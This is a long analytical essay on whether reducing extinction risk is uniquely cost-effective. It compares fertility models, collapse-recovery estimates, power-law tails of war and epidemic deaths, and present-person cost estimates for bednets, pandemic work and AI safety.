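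In the Malthusian model, named after Thomas Malthus's essay of 1798, people have more children when they can afford them, and a fixed stock of natural resources limits how many people can live. Halving the population leaves more resources for each family, births rise above replacement, and numbers climb back to the old ceiling. The ratio is below 1, and it is close to zero if most of the future comes after the recovery. (In one sentence of his online summary, Alexandrie gives recovery a ratio above 1, which reverses the direction.)

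Other researchers think that social norms about the ideal family mostly determine how many children people have. Survivors would then have as many children as they would have had without the catastrophe. A population that lost half its members would stay half as large as it would otherwise have been, and the ratio would be 1 for a catastrophe of any size. Preventing extinction would then be as good a use of the next dollar as preventing a smaller disaster.

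The third model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, is the standard tool for studying modern fertility. Parents value both their own consumption and their children, and the model does not depend on a fixed stock of natural resources. Higher wealth lets survivors afford more children, but higher wages mean that parents give up more income for each hour they spend on a child, which reduces births. Alexandrie and Eden ran the model with standard values, in which each child takes up 16% of a parent's working time. The wealth effect is larger for losses below about 13% of the population, so the population partly recovers. For greater losses, the wage effect is larger and the population shrinks further.

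The ratio is highest for a loss of about 35%. An online commentary on the published chapter, also titled *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, puts the peak at just under 2.4. Under this calibration, a pandemic that killed about a third of humanity would eventually leave the population more than 80% smaller (35% multiplied by 2.4). This is hard to believe as a forecast. The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans, and Europe's population recovered within about two centuries, although medieval Europe was much closer to the Malthusian model than the modern world is. Alexandrie and Eden ask readers to conclude only that some smaller catastrophes could have a ratio above 1.

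Even if the curve were right, no one could buy protection against only a 35% loss. The same commentary points out that a dollar of pandemic preparation makes mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics all less likely. A real project's ratio is therefore an average across all the severities it affects. This also applies to projects described as extinction work, so averaging makes the two kinds of project look more alike without showing which is better.

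### Losing people and capital together

Alexandrie and Eden's most general result does not depend on the calibration. Parents in these models choose how many children to have based on their wages and wealth, which depend on the amount of capital per worker. A nuclear war that killed 50% of the world's people and destroyed 50% of its capital would leave capital per worker unchanged. If an economy half the size produces half as much, each survivor would earn the same as without the war and have the same number of children. The population would never make up the loss, so the ratio is 1.

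The cause of a disaster matters as well as its death toll. Wars and asteroid impacts destroy buildings and machines along with people, whereas a pandemic leaves them intact. In the Malthusian model, losing half the people and half the capital still leaves each survivor with more land, and the population recovers. Alexandrie notes that recovery fails in all three models only if the disaster also destroys natural resources in the same proportion.

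The result also assumes that technology would advance just as fast in a smaller world. Alexandrie and Eden mention, but set aside, the theory that it advances more slowly when fewer people are having ideas. If that theory is right, the survivors' descendants would be poorer than the model predicts, and equal losses would no longer leave family size unchanged.

### Bednets with capital

If losing people and capital in equal proportion does permanent damage, then adding them in equal proportion should bring a permanent gain. Alexandrie and Eden use this to design an alternative to reducing extinction risk, which is to save a life with bednets and add enough to the world's capital stock to keep capital per person the same.

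World output per person is about $12,000 a year, and roughly a third of it, $4,000, is income from capital. Capital has to earn about 10% a year, 5% for the investor and 5% to replace what wears out, so $4,000 of income implies $40,000 of capital per person. Adding $5,000 for the nets brings the total to $45,000, of which 89% is capital. This capital must go to the people whose lives the nets save, because their wealth affects how many children they have. The money for it must also come out of consumption, since moving existing investment would not increase the total amount of capital.

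At that price $100 saves 0.0022 lives, which enlarges a world of 8 billion by 0.0022 ÷ (8 × 10⁹). If the enlargement is permanent, it applies to the whole future. With Greaves and MacAskill's main figure of 10²⁴ future lives, the gain is

*0.0022 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10⁹) = 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives per $100*

The corresponding figures for pandemic work and asteroid detection are 2 × 10⁸ and 300,000. The nets and capital therefore do over 1,000 times as much good as the pandemic work. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI works out at 10¹² lives per $100, nearly four times the figure for the nets and capital, but Alexandrie and Eden don't make this comparison.

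Alexandrie and Eden aim to show with this package that at least one project other than extinction work could have a lasting effect on population size. They do not recommend the package, which they call unconventional and perhaps politically impractical, and they say readers should not take the number literally. The number depends on the Barro-Becker model holding indefinitely, including in any future where cloning or mind uploading changes how people reproduce.

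The figure of 10²⁴ lives is also a problem because it comes from a small chance that humanity fills the Solar System or the galaxy with as many people as each region could support. The Malthusian model describes just such a population, one at the limit of its resources, and in that model the effect of the nets disappears. The estimate therefore takes its population size from one kind of future and the permanence of the nets' effect from another.

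If low birth rates persist instead, Geruso and Spears's projection of 30 billion future births better suits a model without resource limits. Each life saved then leads to fewer than four later lives, at about $12,000 each. Spending the same money on nets alone would save more people.

### If resource limits return

Few economists think the Malthusian model explains modern fertility, which has fallen as incomes have risen. Alexandrie and Eden give two reasons why it might apply again. Groups with high fertility could come to dominate the population, though Thorstad doubts this. AI could also allow machine labour and capital to multiply until energy or land runs short.

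The timescale supports this reply. Norms can keep a gap open for centuries, but it closes if the population ever reaches a ceiling. A population that grows by 10% each generation doubles in a little over seven generations, or about 180 years, so losing half its members delays it from reaching the ceiling by that long. Alexandrie and Eden cite Ord's estimate that each year's delay in settling other galaxies puts 2 × 10⁻⁸% of the reachable universe permanently out of reach, because space is expanding. A 180-year delay would lose less than four parts in 100 million of such a future, so the ratio for the 50% loss is less than one in ten million.

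A world that starts with half the population catches up with the larger one only if people have more children because the population is smaller, or if growth continues until it meets a limit. If norms about family size change for reasons unrelated to population size, the smaller world stays half as large.

Resource limits would not make lifesaving the best option either. If farmland limits the population, preventing the permanent destruction of 1% of it keeps the population 1% higher forever, and that work has a ratio of 1, the same as work to reduce extinction risk.

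### One death as a share of the future

The argument does not need the capital or the economic models. On average, each person alive today is the ancestor of an equal share of all future people. If nobody has extra children to make up for a family line that ends, one random death removes about one eight-billionth of the future, so extinction is only about 10¹⁰ times as bad as one death. This ratio is the same whether the future contains 10¹⁵ people or 10³⁵.

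The size of the future then no longer affects the comparison between causes. Since $1 billion of nets saves about 0.0023% of humanity, a project of the same cost that reduces extinction risk would have to cut the risk by 0.0023 percentage points to match it, which is also the break-even point for someone who counts only present lives. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of AI safety work cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points, so the nets would do more than twice as much good.

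Extinction is worse relative to a single death if survivors would replace some of the descendants lost through that death. In the basic case, with no replacement, extinction is about 10¹⁰ times as bad as one death. If survivors replaced a fifth of the missing descendants, the ratio would be 1.25 times as large. Even someone who is 99% sure that other families would fully replace the missing line must still count the 1% chance that they would not, which makes extinction about 10¹² times as bad as one death. That is 100 times the basic ratio, but far below the 10²⁴ or more that simple estimates imply.

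These figures assume the future is equally large whether or not lost families are replaced, but a population that grows to use all available resources will be much larger than one whose norms keep it small. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a future of 10¹⁴ lives with no replacement and assigns a 1% chance to a resource-limited future of 10²⁴. By her estimate, one death removes about 12,000 expected future lives, almost all of them in the smaller future. Extinction removes 10²², almost all of them in the larger one. Extinction is then nearly 10¹⁸ times as bad as a death, although she thinks the resource-limited future is very unlikely.

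The 10¹⁰ figure is therefore right only if the largest futures are also ones in which people leave resources unused. This might be true for a time if settlers fill new planets slowly, as Thorstad describes. It is implausible for digital minds, since whoever runs them can copy them until the energy runs out. Alexandrie and Eden concede in a footnote that resource-limited futures may account for most of the expected value even if they are unlikely.

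### Whether the survivors would die out

These models assume that someone survives to have children. A smaller catastrophe could also lead to extinction if the collapse that followed killed all the survivors. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* examines three cases.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
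|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, before accounting for any damage to the climate or infrastructure.

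Rodriguez's first reason is that a group of 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of each sex, may have sufficient genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, so many survivors would already know how to live without modern systems. She estimates that the others, once fighting over supplies had reduced their numbers, could live on stored food for one to ten years while they learned to farm, hunt or fish. She takes seriously the cases of well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably, but survivors of a collapse would have libraries, lighters, knives and neighbours who could farm.

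Extinction is also less likely if the survivors live in many separate groups. If 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, it is 45%. But 99% is a very pessimistic assumption for a group the size of a small city.

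The calculation assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others', which Rodriguez acknowledges is a weak point. If there is a 10% chance that one cause, such as a persistent engineered pathogen, kills every group, the risk of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are. She calls the work a first step and reports spending one to ten hours on each of several sub-questions. Her conclusion is still plausible for catastrophes that leave millions of people alive, because an error in any single estimate would have to be enormous to change it.

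### What the survivors would rebuild

Survivors of a catastrophe would not necessarily recover. In a companion draft, Rodriguez asked whether a world of hunter-gatherers would regain modern technology. Farming began independently in several places after the last glacial period ended, so she expects people to reinvent it wherever the climate allows. The industrial revolution happened only once, and historians disagree about whether Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to one. We can learn very little from a single event about how rare its causes are.

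She took the roughly 250,000 years from the first Homo sapiens to modern technology as an upper limit, and guessed that leftover machines, books and knowledge would let survivors redevelop that technology 3 to 90 times faster. That gives a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic one of 1,000 to 33,000. If the only danger in the meantime is natural hazards, with a one in 870,000 chance of causing extinction each year, she puts the odds of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. The odds would still be about 90% if recovery took 90,000 years, the average in her most pessimistic version of industrial history. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill guessed that the odds of recovery are 95% if there is coal to burn and 90% if there is not.

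Rodriguez published the draft more than two years after she stopped work on it, and warned that parts of it are likely to be substantially wrong. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

Her odds also stop at the point where people regain modern technology. A rebuilt civilisation would face engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons all over again, perhaps with fewer resources. The cost of a collapse is therefore

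*share of extinction's cost = 1 − chance of rebuilding × (prospects of the rebuilt civilisation ÷ our prospects)*

If survivors of a collapse have a 97% chance of rebuilding, and the rebuilt civilisation would have the same prospects as ours, the collapse loses 3% as much expected future value as extinction. If the rebuilt civilisation would have half our prospects, the collapse loses about 52% as much.

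*Two tools for rethinking existential risk* provides a calculator for this problem. Users enter the probabilities of moving between states such as preindustrial society, industrial society, the present time of perils and settlement of several planets. The calculator allows for any number of collapses and restarts. It treats the value of the future as all or nothing, so only the chance of eventually settling other stars matters. One set of inputs gave these results.

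| Starting point | Chance of settling other stars | Cost of falling to it, compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.52 | – |
| Preindustrial society | 0.23 | 56% |
| Industrial society | 0.27 | 48% |
| A later time of perils | 0.28 | 47% |

The last row accounts for most of the loss. A civilisation that has climbed back to modern technology has only 54% of our chance of success, which alone is a loss 47% as large as extinction. Falling to preindustrial society adds nine percentage points. The inputs are guesses, as the calculator's creator acknowledges, and other users have entered very different ones.

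The main argument that a rebuilt civilisation would have worse prospects is that each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues that this might dramatically reduce humanity's chance of flourishing after a catastrophe that falls short of extinction. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* estimates that phosphorus, which crops need, would probably run out around the second or third restart, but allows that the first few restarts could have better prospects than ours. Rodriguez thinks phosphorus will not limit farming for several centuries at least, and expects scrap metal, engines and books to speed recovery. The prospects of a rebuilt civilisation contribute more than any other factor to the loss from a collapse, but they have the least evidence behind them because there is no second civilisation to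 study.

### How many catastrophes would have to be permanent

The forecasting tournament's estimates can be used to calculate how likely recovery must be for extinction to be the larger concern. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity and a 1% chance of extinction, which leaves 8% for catastrophes with survivors. (Subtracting medians is only approximate.) If a share *x* of these catastrophes permanently destroyed the future, their expected loss would equal that of extinction when 8% × *x* = 1%, so *x* is about 12%. The median expert gave 20% and 6%, which leaves 14% and a break-even share of 6 ÷ 14, or about 43%.

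The break-even also applies to partial losses, since a 12% chance of losing the whole future is the same expected loss as losing 12% of it for certain. This table gives the expected loss from all the smaller catastrophes as a multiple of the expected loss from extinction.

| Average share of the future lost per smaller catastrophe | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Rodriguez's lowest odds of recovery, equal prospects) | 0.2 | 0.07 |
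| 12.5% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 43% | 3.4 | 1 |
| 56% (every catastrophe returns humanity to preindustrial society) | 4.5 | 1.3 |

If social norms set family size, the average share of the future lost equals the average share of people killed. On the superforecasters' figures, an average death toll of 12.5% would make the expected loss from catastrophes with survivors equal to that from extinction. That is only slightly above the 10% that every catastrophe in the forecast exceeds. On the experts' figures, the average would have to be 43%. The experts, who are more worried about extinction, therefore need less confidence in recovery to justify putting extinction first.

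These multiples compare how much of the future each kind of disaster threatens. A funder also needs to know how much a dollar would reduce the risk of each, and smaller catastrophes may be easier to prevent because governments and researchers have more experience with them.

The last row is far too pessimistic as an average. Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere even if half of humanity died, and a catastrophe that kills 15% would probably leave most governments and industries working. If one in four smaller catastrophes led to a collapse that halved humanity's prospects, and the rest did no lasting damage, the average loss would be 12.5%, which is the superforecasters' break-even. Whether one in four is too high depends on how many of the catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity go on to kill most of it.

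## How probability falls as severity rises

Very few catastrophes in history have killed a tenth of humanity, and none has killed most of it. To estimate how often a catastrophe that kills a tenth would go on to kill most people, researchers study smaller disasters. They measure how fast the chance of a disaster falls as its death toll rises, then extend the curve to death tolls larger than any on record.

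### The tail index

For wars, epidemics and earthquakes, the curve often looks like a power law:

*chance that an event kills more than x people = (m ÷ x)^α*

Here *m* is the smallest death toll the law covers, and α is the tail index. An event ten times as deadly is 10^α times as rare, which is about three times as rare if α is 0.5 and 100 times as rare if α is 2. The lower the index, the more common huge events are relative to smaller ones.

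Some researchers publish a different exponent, which describes the chance of an event of almost exactly size *x* instead of one larger than *x*. That exponent is always one more than the tail index α, and confusing the two can reverse a conclusion. Clauset (2019) uses the higher one in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*. He studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and got 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, so the tail index is 0.53. *How bad could a war get*, a literature review by Stephen Clare and Rani Martin, reports exponents from 1.35 to 1.74, with a mean of 1.60, from six papers and a book. Subtracting one gives tail indexes from 0.35 to 0.74, with a mean of 0.60.

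Clauset's forecast confirms this reading. His model gives a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War (16.6 million battle deaths) in any hundred years. A tail index of 0.53 gives about 37%, which is close to that, while an index of 1.53 would give about one in 5,000.

The evidence on epidemics is similar. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. They estimated the inverse of the tail index α at 1.62, so α is about 0.62. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same list but started the power law at 33,000 deaths instead of 200,000, and got an α of 0.34. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, found an α of 0.71 for epidemics since 1600. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths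 in conflicts and disasters* (2016) covers earthquakes, storms and accidents as well as wars.

| Events | Source | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | Clauset | 0.53 |
| Wars, six papers and a book | *How bad could a war get* | 0.35–0.74 |
| Armed conflicts, three databases | *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | 0.54–0.64 |
| Disasters of all kinds | *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | 0.48 |
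| 72 epidemics since 429 BC | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 |
| The same epidemics, lower starting point | Corral | 0.34 |
| Epidemics since 1600 | Marani and colleagues | 0.71 |

### Which severities carry most of the expected deaths

All these estimates are below 1, and that matters more than their exact values. Suppose harm is proportional to deaths, and compare wars that kill between 1 and 10 million people with wars that kill between 100,000 and 1 million. The larger wars kill ten times as many people each, but they are 10^α times as rare. Their expected deaths therefore differ by a factor of 10 ÷ 10^α. In general, the expected harm in the tenfold band that starts at *x* is proportional to

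*x^(1 − α)*

If α is exactly 1, every band contributes equally to expected deaths. Smaller events account for most of the expected deaths when α is above 1, and the largest events do when it is below 1. At the average index for wars, 0.6, each band accounts for 2.5 times as many expected deaths as the one below it. At Corral's index of 0.34 for epidemics, the ratio is about 4.5. At an index of 1.6, it would be only a quarter.

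The historical totals fit an index below 1. The median epidemic on Cirillo and Taleb's list killed 76,000 people. The average is much higher, at 4.9 million, because the Black Death accounts for about two-fifths of all the deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that anyone trying to avert the most expected deaths may do better to focus on the worst possible attacks.

Grilo (2024), in *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, reached the opposite conclusion about wars because he mistook the average of 1.60 for the tail index. He calculated that spending to save lives in wars 1,000 times as deadly should be only 0.00158% as large. With the correct index of 0.6, the same reasoning gives 1.58%. Even the corrected figure compares wars with two exact death tolls, whereas no project aims to save lives only in wars of one exact size.

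Stan Pinsent, replying to Grilo, suggested comparing ranges instead, such as wars with 10 to 100 deaths and wars with 100,000 to 1 million. Grilo worked out that the smaller wars would then carry 251 times as many expected deaths. With an index of 0.6, the larger wars carry 40 times as many. (Clauset's fit does not extend to wars with under 7,061 deaths, but the factor of 40 holds for any two ranges that are four tenfold steps apart.)

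Grilo is right in his wider criticism of a report from Founders Pledge, which advises donors. The report argues that preventing a nuclear war that kills a billion people would be 10,000 times as effective as preventing a terrorist attack that kills 100,000, all else being equal. This ignores how much rarer the larger event is. At an index of 0.6, it is about 250 times less likely, so the advantage falls from 10,000 times to about 40.

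### Extending the curve to extinction

Clare had earlier used a power law to estimate the chance of an extinction-level war this century at just under 1%. He assumed that a new war breaks out about every two years, as in the past, and took the curve from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller. On Braumoeller's figures, any one war has a 1 in 200 chance of killing twice as many people as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion. Clauset's exponent and starting point give almost the same chance of killing 8 billion, 3.3 in 10,000.

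The agreement offers limited reassurance, since both calculations extend a similar curve to a death toll hundreds of times larger than any in the data. Over that range, small differences in the index have a large effect on the estimated probability. Between 7,061 deaths and 8 billion, moving α from 0.35 to 0.74 lowers the chance by a factor of about 230. The estimate also depends on where the curve starts. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used an index of 0.41 and started the curve at a single death, which implies that one war in 10,000 kills more than 5 billion people. Clauset's curve falls more steeply but starts at 7,061 deaths, and it implies four in 10,000.

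A power law also has no upper limit, although no war can kill more people than are alive. When α is below 1, the average of an unlimited power law is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb avoid this by transforming the death tolls, fitting the power law to the transformed numbers, and converting back. Their formula barely changes tolls far below the world population (the Black Death's 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million) but turns a toll equal to the whole population into infinity. The resulting average for epidemics above 200,000 deaths is 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the record. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) had used the same method on 2,000 years of wars and also found a true average well above the recorded one.

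The limit alone does not make near-extinction very unlikely. Cirillo and Taleb's fitted values imply that about 1.3% of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people would kill over a tenth of today's population, and that about one in 20 of those would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. The formula does not account for how hard it would be for a disease to reach the last villages and islands. Koehler, a critic of Clare's estimate, made the same point about wars, arguing that they would be unlikely to continue once 90% of the population was dead.

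Corral found that a log-normal curve describes the 72 epidemics as well as a power law does. On logarithmic axes, the log-normal bends slowly downwards, while the power law stays straight. At the size of the Black Death, his two curves differ by a factor of less than three. But the power law implies that about one epidemic in 120 would kill 7.7 billion people, and the log-normal about one in 2,700. The list of epidemics is too incomplete to show which curve is right. Between 735 and 1485 it contains only the Black Death, whereas after 2000 it contains an epidemic every two years.

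The estimated chance that a war causes human extinction can depend heavily on the choice of curve. In *Can a war cause human extinction*, Grilo fitted 111 types of curve to the yearly deaths of combatants as a share of world population. A power law gave a 0.0122% chance of extinction each year, while a generalised Pareto curve, a more flexible relative of the power law, gave exactly zero. Both matched the most violent years almost perfectly. Grilo took the median of all his results, 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year, or one extinction in about 15 trillion years.

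Clare accepted that his own estimate had been too high but found Grilo's impossible to believe, given more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, research on biological weapons and military interest in AI. The median is also the wrong figure to use in calculating an expected value. Someone who thinks the power law has only a 1% chance of being right, and assumes zero risk under every other curve, should still expect a yearly risk of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 20 million times Grilo's median. Grilo prefers the median because a single badly fitting model could dominate the mean. But the power law does not fit badly, and the records do not extend far enough to show which curve is right.

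Finally, extrapolation assumes that the future resembles the past. Clare thinks that machine guns, bombs and global trade made larger wars possible and that newer weapons have done so again. Grilo answers that the area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962. Clauset found that a model with constant risk explains the whole period since 1823, including the relative peace after 1945. That peace would have to last about another century before anyone could distinguish it from luck. Clauset's result rules out a dramatic change in the past, but a new weapon could still change the odds.

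A theory of how wars grow would be better than a curve alone. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines yearly deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. From one year to the next, fighting was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier as to become less deadly by the same factor. Multiplying deaths this way year after year produces a few enormous wars. Civil wars tended to calm down once they became very large, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating. This supports a long tail for wars between states, up to the sizes the data cover. It doesn't show that armies could or would keep escalating until nobody was left.

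### A life saved when few people remain

Grilo's main argument concerns the value of saving lives instead of the number of deaths. He measures severity by the ratio of the population at the start of a year to the population at its end. If 90% of people die, the ratio is 10, and if 99.9% die, it is 1,000. He makes three assumptions:

- The chance that the ratio exceeds *R* is proportional to R^(−α).
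- A life saved is worth *R* times as much as a life saved in normal times, because one person makes a larger difference to the future when fewer remain.
- The cost of saving a life does not depend on *R*.

He gets α from the superforecasters' answers in the forecasting tournament, 9.05% for a global catastrophe and 1% for extinction. The first corresponds to a ratio of 1.11. The tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, so the second, with 10.1 billion people alive beforehand, corresponds to a ratio of 2.02 million. The index that joins the two points is

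*α = ln(0.0905 ÷ 0.01) ÷ ln(2,020,000 ÷ 1.11) = 0.153*

On the experts' forecasts, it is 0.084.

Under a power law, the probability per unit of *R* is proportional to R^(−α − 1). Multiplying this by the value of a life, *R*, gives R^(−α), which falls as the catastrophe gets worse. The result at a ratio of 1,000 is 35% of the result at a ratio of 1 using the superforecasters' index, and 56% using the experts'. Grilo concludes that saving lives in normal times does more for the long-term future than saving them in catastrophes.

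The conclusion depends on measuring probability per unit of *R*. When *R* rises from 10 to 11, survivors fall from 10% of the population to 9.1%, but when it rises from 1,000 to 1,001, they fall only from 0.1% to 0.0999%. The second step covers a far narrower range of outcomes, so its probability is bound to be tiny. Pinsent raised this problem, and Grilo said he was not sure he had understood the question.

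Other groupings give the opposite answer. The value per tenfold band of the ratio is proportional to R^(1 − α), which rises with R whenever α is below 1. The value per percentage point of the population killed is proportional to R^(2 − α), which rises faster. No grouping is correct in itself, so a funder needs to know which range of severities a project would protect against and what that protection costs.

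This calculation uses Grilo's assumptions, but he did not make it. Suppose a preparation costs as much as saving one life today, lasts until 2100, and would save one life if a catastrophe of a given severity struck. The table shows its expected value in lives saved today. The last column combines the superforecasters' 9.05% chance of a global catastrophe with the average tail index for wars.

| Share of people killed | Superforecasters (α = 0.153) | Experts (α = 0.084) | Tail like that of wars (α = 0.6) |
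|---|---|---|---|
| 10–90% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 90–99% | 0.70 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 99–99.9% | 5.0 | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| 99.9–99.99% | 35 | 75 | 3.5 |
| 99.99–99.999% | 245 | 618 | 8.7 |

Saving a life today is better than preparing for catastrophes that kill less than 90% of people, but worse than preparing for those that kill more than 99%. From the second row on, the value rises with each row by a factor of about seven for superforecasters, eight for experts and 2.5 with the index for wars. Grilo's conclusion would still hold if the cost of saving a life rose at least as fast.

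Cost could easily make that difference. If the preparation had to be renewed every year until 2100, it would be worth about a 78th as much, and on the superforecasters' figures only the last row would beat saving a life today. Grilo feels that a severe catastrophe offers more chances to save lives and that this roughly cancels the greater difficulty of preparing for it, but he gives no data for either effect.

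The curve itself is also doubtful. A power law through the superforecasters' two answers gives a 6.5% chance of a catastrophe that kills over 90% of people and a 4.5% chance of one that kills over 99%. Half of all global catastrophes would then kill over 99% of people. It is much more natural to suppose that most would kill between 10% and 90%, and that extinction would come mainly from a few causes that behave differently. In that case, the probabilities in the middle rows of the table are too high.

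### When the largest events have a different cause

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher who commented on Grilo's post, objected that the argument relied heavily on the power law. In some systems, a separate mechanism produces the very largest events, making them much larger than the smaller ones would suggest. Specialists call such events "dragon kings". Cotton-Barratt thinks that nearly all the risk of extinction within a single year comes from some powerful new technology, which would be such a mechanism.

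Grilo replied that tails can also fall faster than a power law. The economist David Roodman found this for solar storms, and Grilo found it for the most violent years of war. In the war data, the curve follows a power law at first, flattens between 0.01% and 0.1% of world population killed, as it would with a dragon king, and then falls steeply. Grilo therefore considers a power law a fair compromise. He accepts that dragon kings are possible, but says that supposing they are common enough to make the largest catastrophes the priority would be "assuming the conclusion".

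His evidence can't resolve the objection, because records of past wars contain no data on a technology that does not exist yet. His own estimates also support Cotton-Barratt. Grilo thinks the tournament's extinction forecasts are too high and puts the risk by 2100 at about 0.1%, almost all of it from advanced AI, so his figure is mostly a judgement about one new technology. A smooth curve joining that figure to the chance of ordinary catastrophes has an index of 0.313, but its middle section describes neither wars and epidemics nor AI.

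Cotton-Barratt therefore found it odd to study extinction through proportional changes in population without analysing it directly. When a cause has its own mechanism, an analyst has to ask how it would start, spread and reach the last survivors.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide that process into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is

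*p = c × g × e*

where *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe at all, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. If *c* is 20%, *g* is 10% and *e* is 5%, the risk of extinction is 0.1%.

Halving any of the three factors halves the extinction risk. The effect of a one-point cut depends on the factor: taking one percentage point off *c* lowers the extinction risk by 0.005 points, while taking one point off *e* lowers it by 0.02. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to look for the factor they can halve the most times with a given amount of money. A factor close to 100% is usually a poor choice. For example, once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, a global catastrophe is almost certain whatever anyone does, so the money should go to finding and deflecting asteroids or to securing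 food supplies.

It makes sense to spread the budget across layers because returns diminish. Once the cheapest improvements to one layer have been made, another layer offers more. Suppose doubling spending on response always cuts *g* by 29%, while doubling spending on either of the other layers cuts its factor by 16%. The best budget then gives half to response and a quarter to each of the others, whatever the starting values of *c*, *g* and *e*. A small donor adding to what others already spend should give everything to the layer where the next dollar buys the largest proportional cut. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this, since they recommend a spread only when the total budget is fairly large.

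The rule changes if the funder also cares about disasters that leave survivors. In the example, halving *c* also lowers the chance of any catastrophe from 20% to 10% and of a global one from 2% to 1%, while halving *e* changes neither. Grilo expects prevention to deserve more money than response, and response more than resilience. Cotton-Barratt agreed that society as a whole should lean towards prevention and response, but pointed out that the paper was only about extinction.

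The tournament's forecasts put the last factor, *e*, at roughly 11% (1 ÷ 9) for superforecasters and 30% (6 ÷ 20) for experts. Grilo's index is the same quantity on another scale, since he calculates it from the ratio of the extinction and catastrophe forecasts. The groups disagree slightly more about whether a global catastrophe would kill everyone than about whether one will happen.

That factor must vary greatly with the cause. To cause extinction, a pandemic would have to reach submarine crews and isolated peoples, and self-sufficient refuges could make that harder. A hostile AI system or a group trying to kill everyone could anticipate the refuges and search for them. A single average for *e* is therefore of little help in deciding whether refuges are worth building.

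The three layers also affect one another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread but delay research on a treatment. A regional war could weaken the cooperation that every layer needs, even if it never became global. A global catastrophe that humanity survived could leave all three layers weaker against the next one.

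## When future people count for less or not at all

Extinction would kill 8 billion people, even if no one were going to live after them. Some moral views give future generations much less weight than people alive today, or none, and governments mostly count their own citizens. In these cases the number of future lives no longer dominates the calculation, so the answer depends much more on how far a given sum of money can reduce the risk.

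### Counting only people alive today

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) estimated what reducing extinction risk is worth to present people alone. The world then had 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. In an extinction, they would therefore lose about 32.5 years each on average, or 247 billion life-years in all. He assumed a 1% extinction risk this century, spread evenly at 0.01% a year, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and reduces the risk by 1% in relative terms.

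Lewis concluded that each year of spending would save about 330,000 life-years, at a mean cost of $9,200 each and a range of $1,500 to $26,000. His stated inputs give a lower cost of about $4,000 each, since one percent of 0.01% is 10⁻⁶, which saves 247,000 life-years. (He used 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.) His mean is higher because he gave the inputs ranges instead of single values, and the cases where the project achieves very little raise the average cost. He thinks the result compares well with what rich countries pay for extra health care, but badly with the best global health programmes. Thorstad's benchmark for bednets is $100 per life-year.

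Counting deaths gives the same ranking. With 8 billion people alive, spending $1 billion to cut extinction risk by 10⁻⁶ averts 8,000 deaths in expectation, at a cost of $125,000 each. Spending the same amount on bednets averts about 182,000 deaths.

Greaves and MacAskill's estimates can be converted in the same way. They assumed 10¹⁴ future lives, or 12,500 for each person alive today, so counting only present people multiplies their estimated cost per life saved by 12,500.

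| Project | Cost per present death averted |
|---|---|
| Bednets | $5,500 |
| AI safety (Greaves and MacAskill) | $12,500 |
| Lewis's project | $125,000 |
| Spaceguard Survey | $25 million |
| Pandemic prevention | $69 million |

Only the AI estimate stays close to bednets in cost per life saved. A reader of Lewis's post assumed a 10% risk of AI killing everyone within 50 years, instead of the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill used, and got $125 per life. Someone who believes that figure doesn't need to count future generations to prefer AI safety to bednets.

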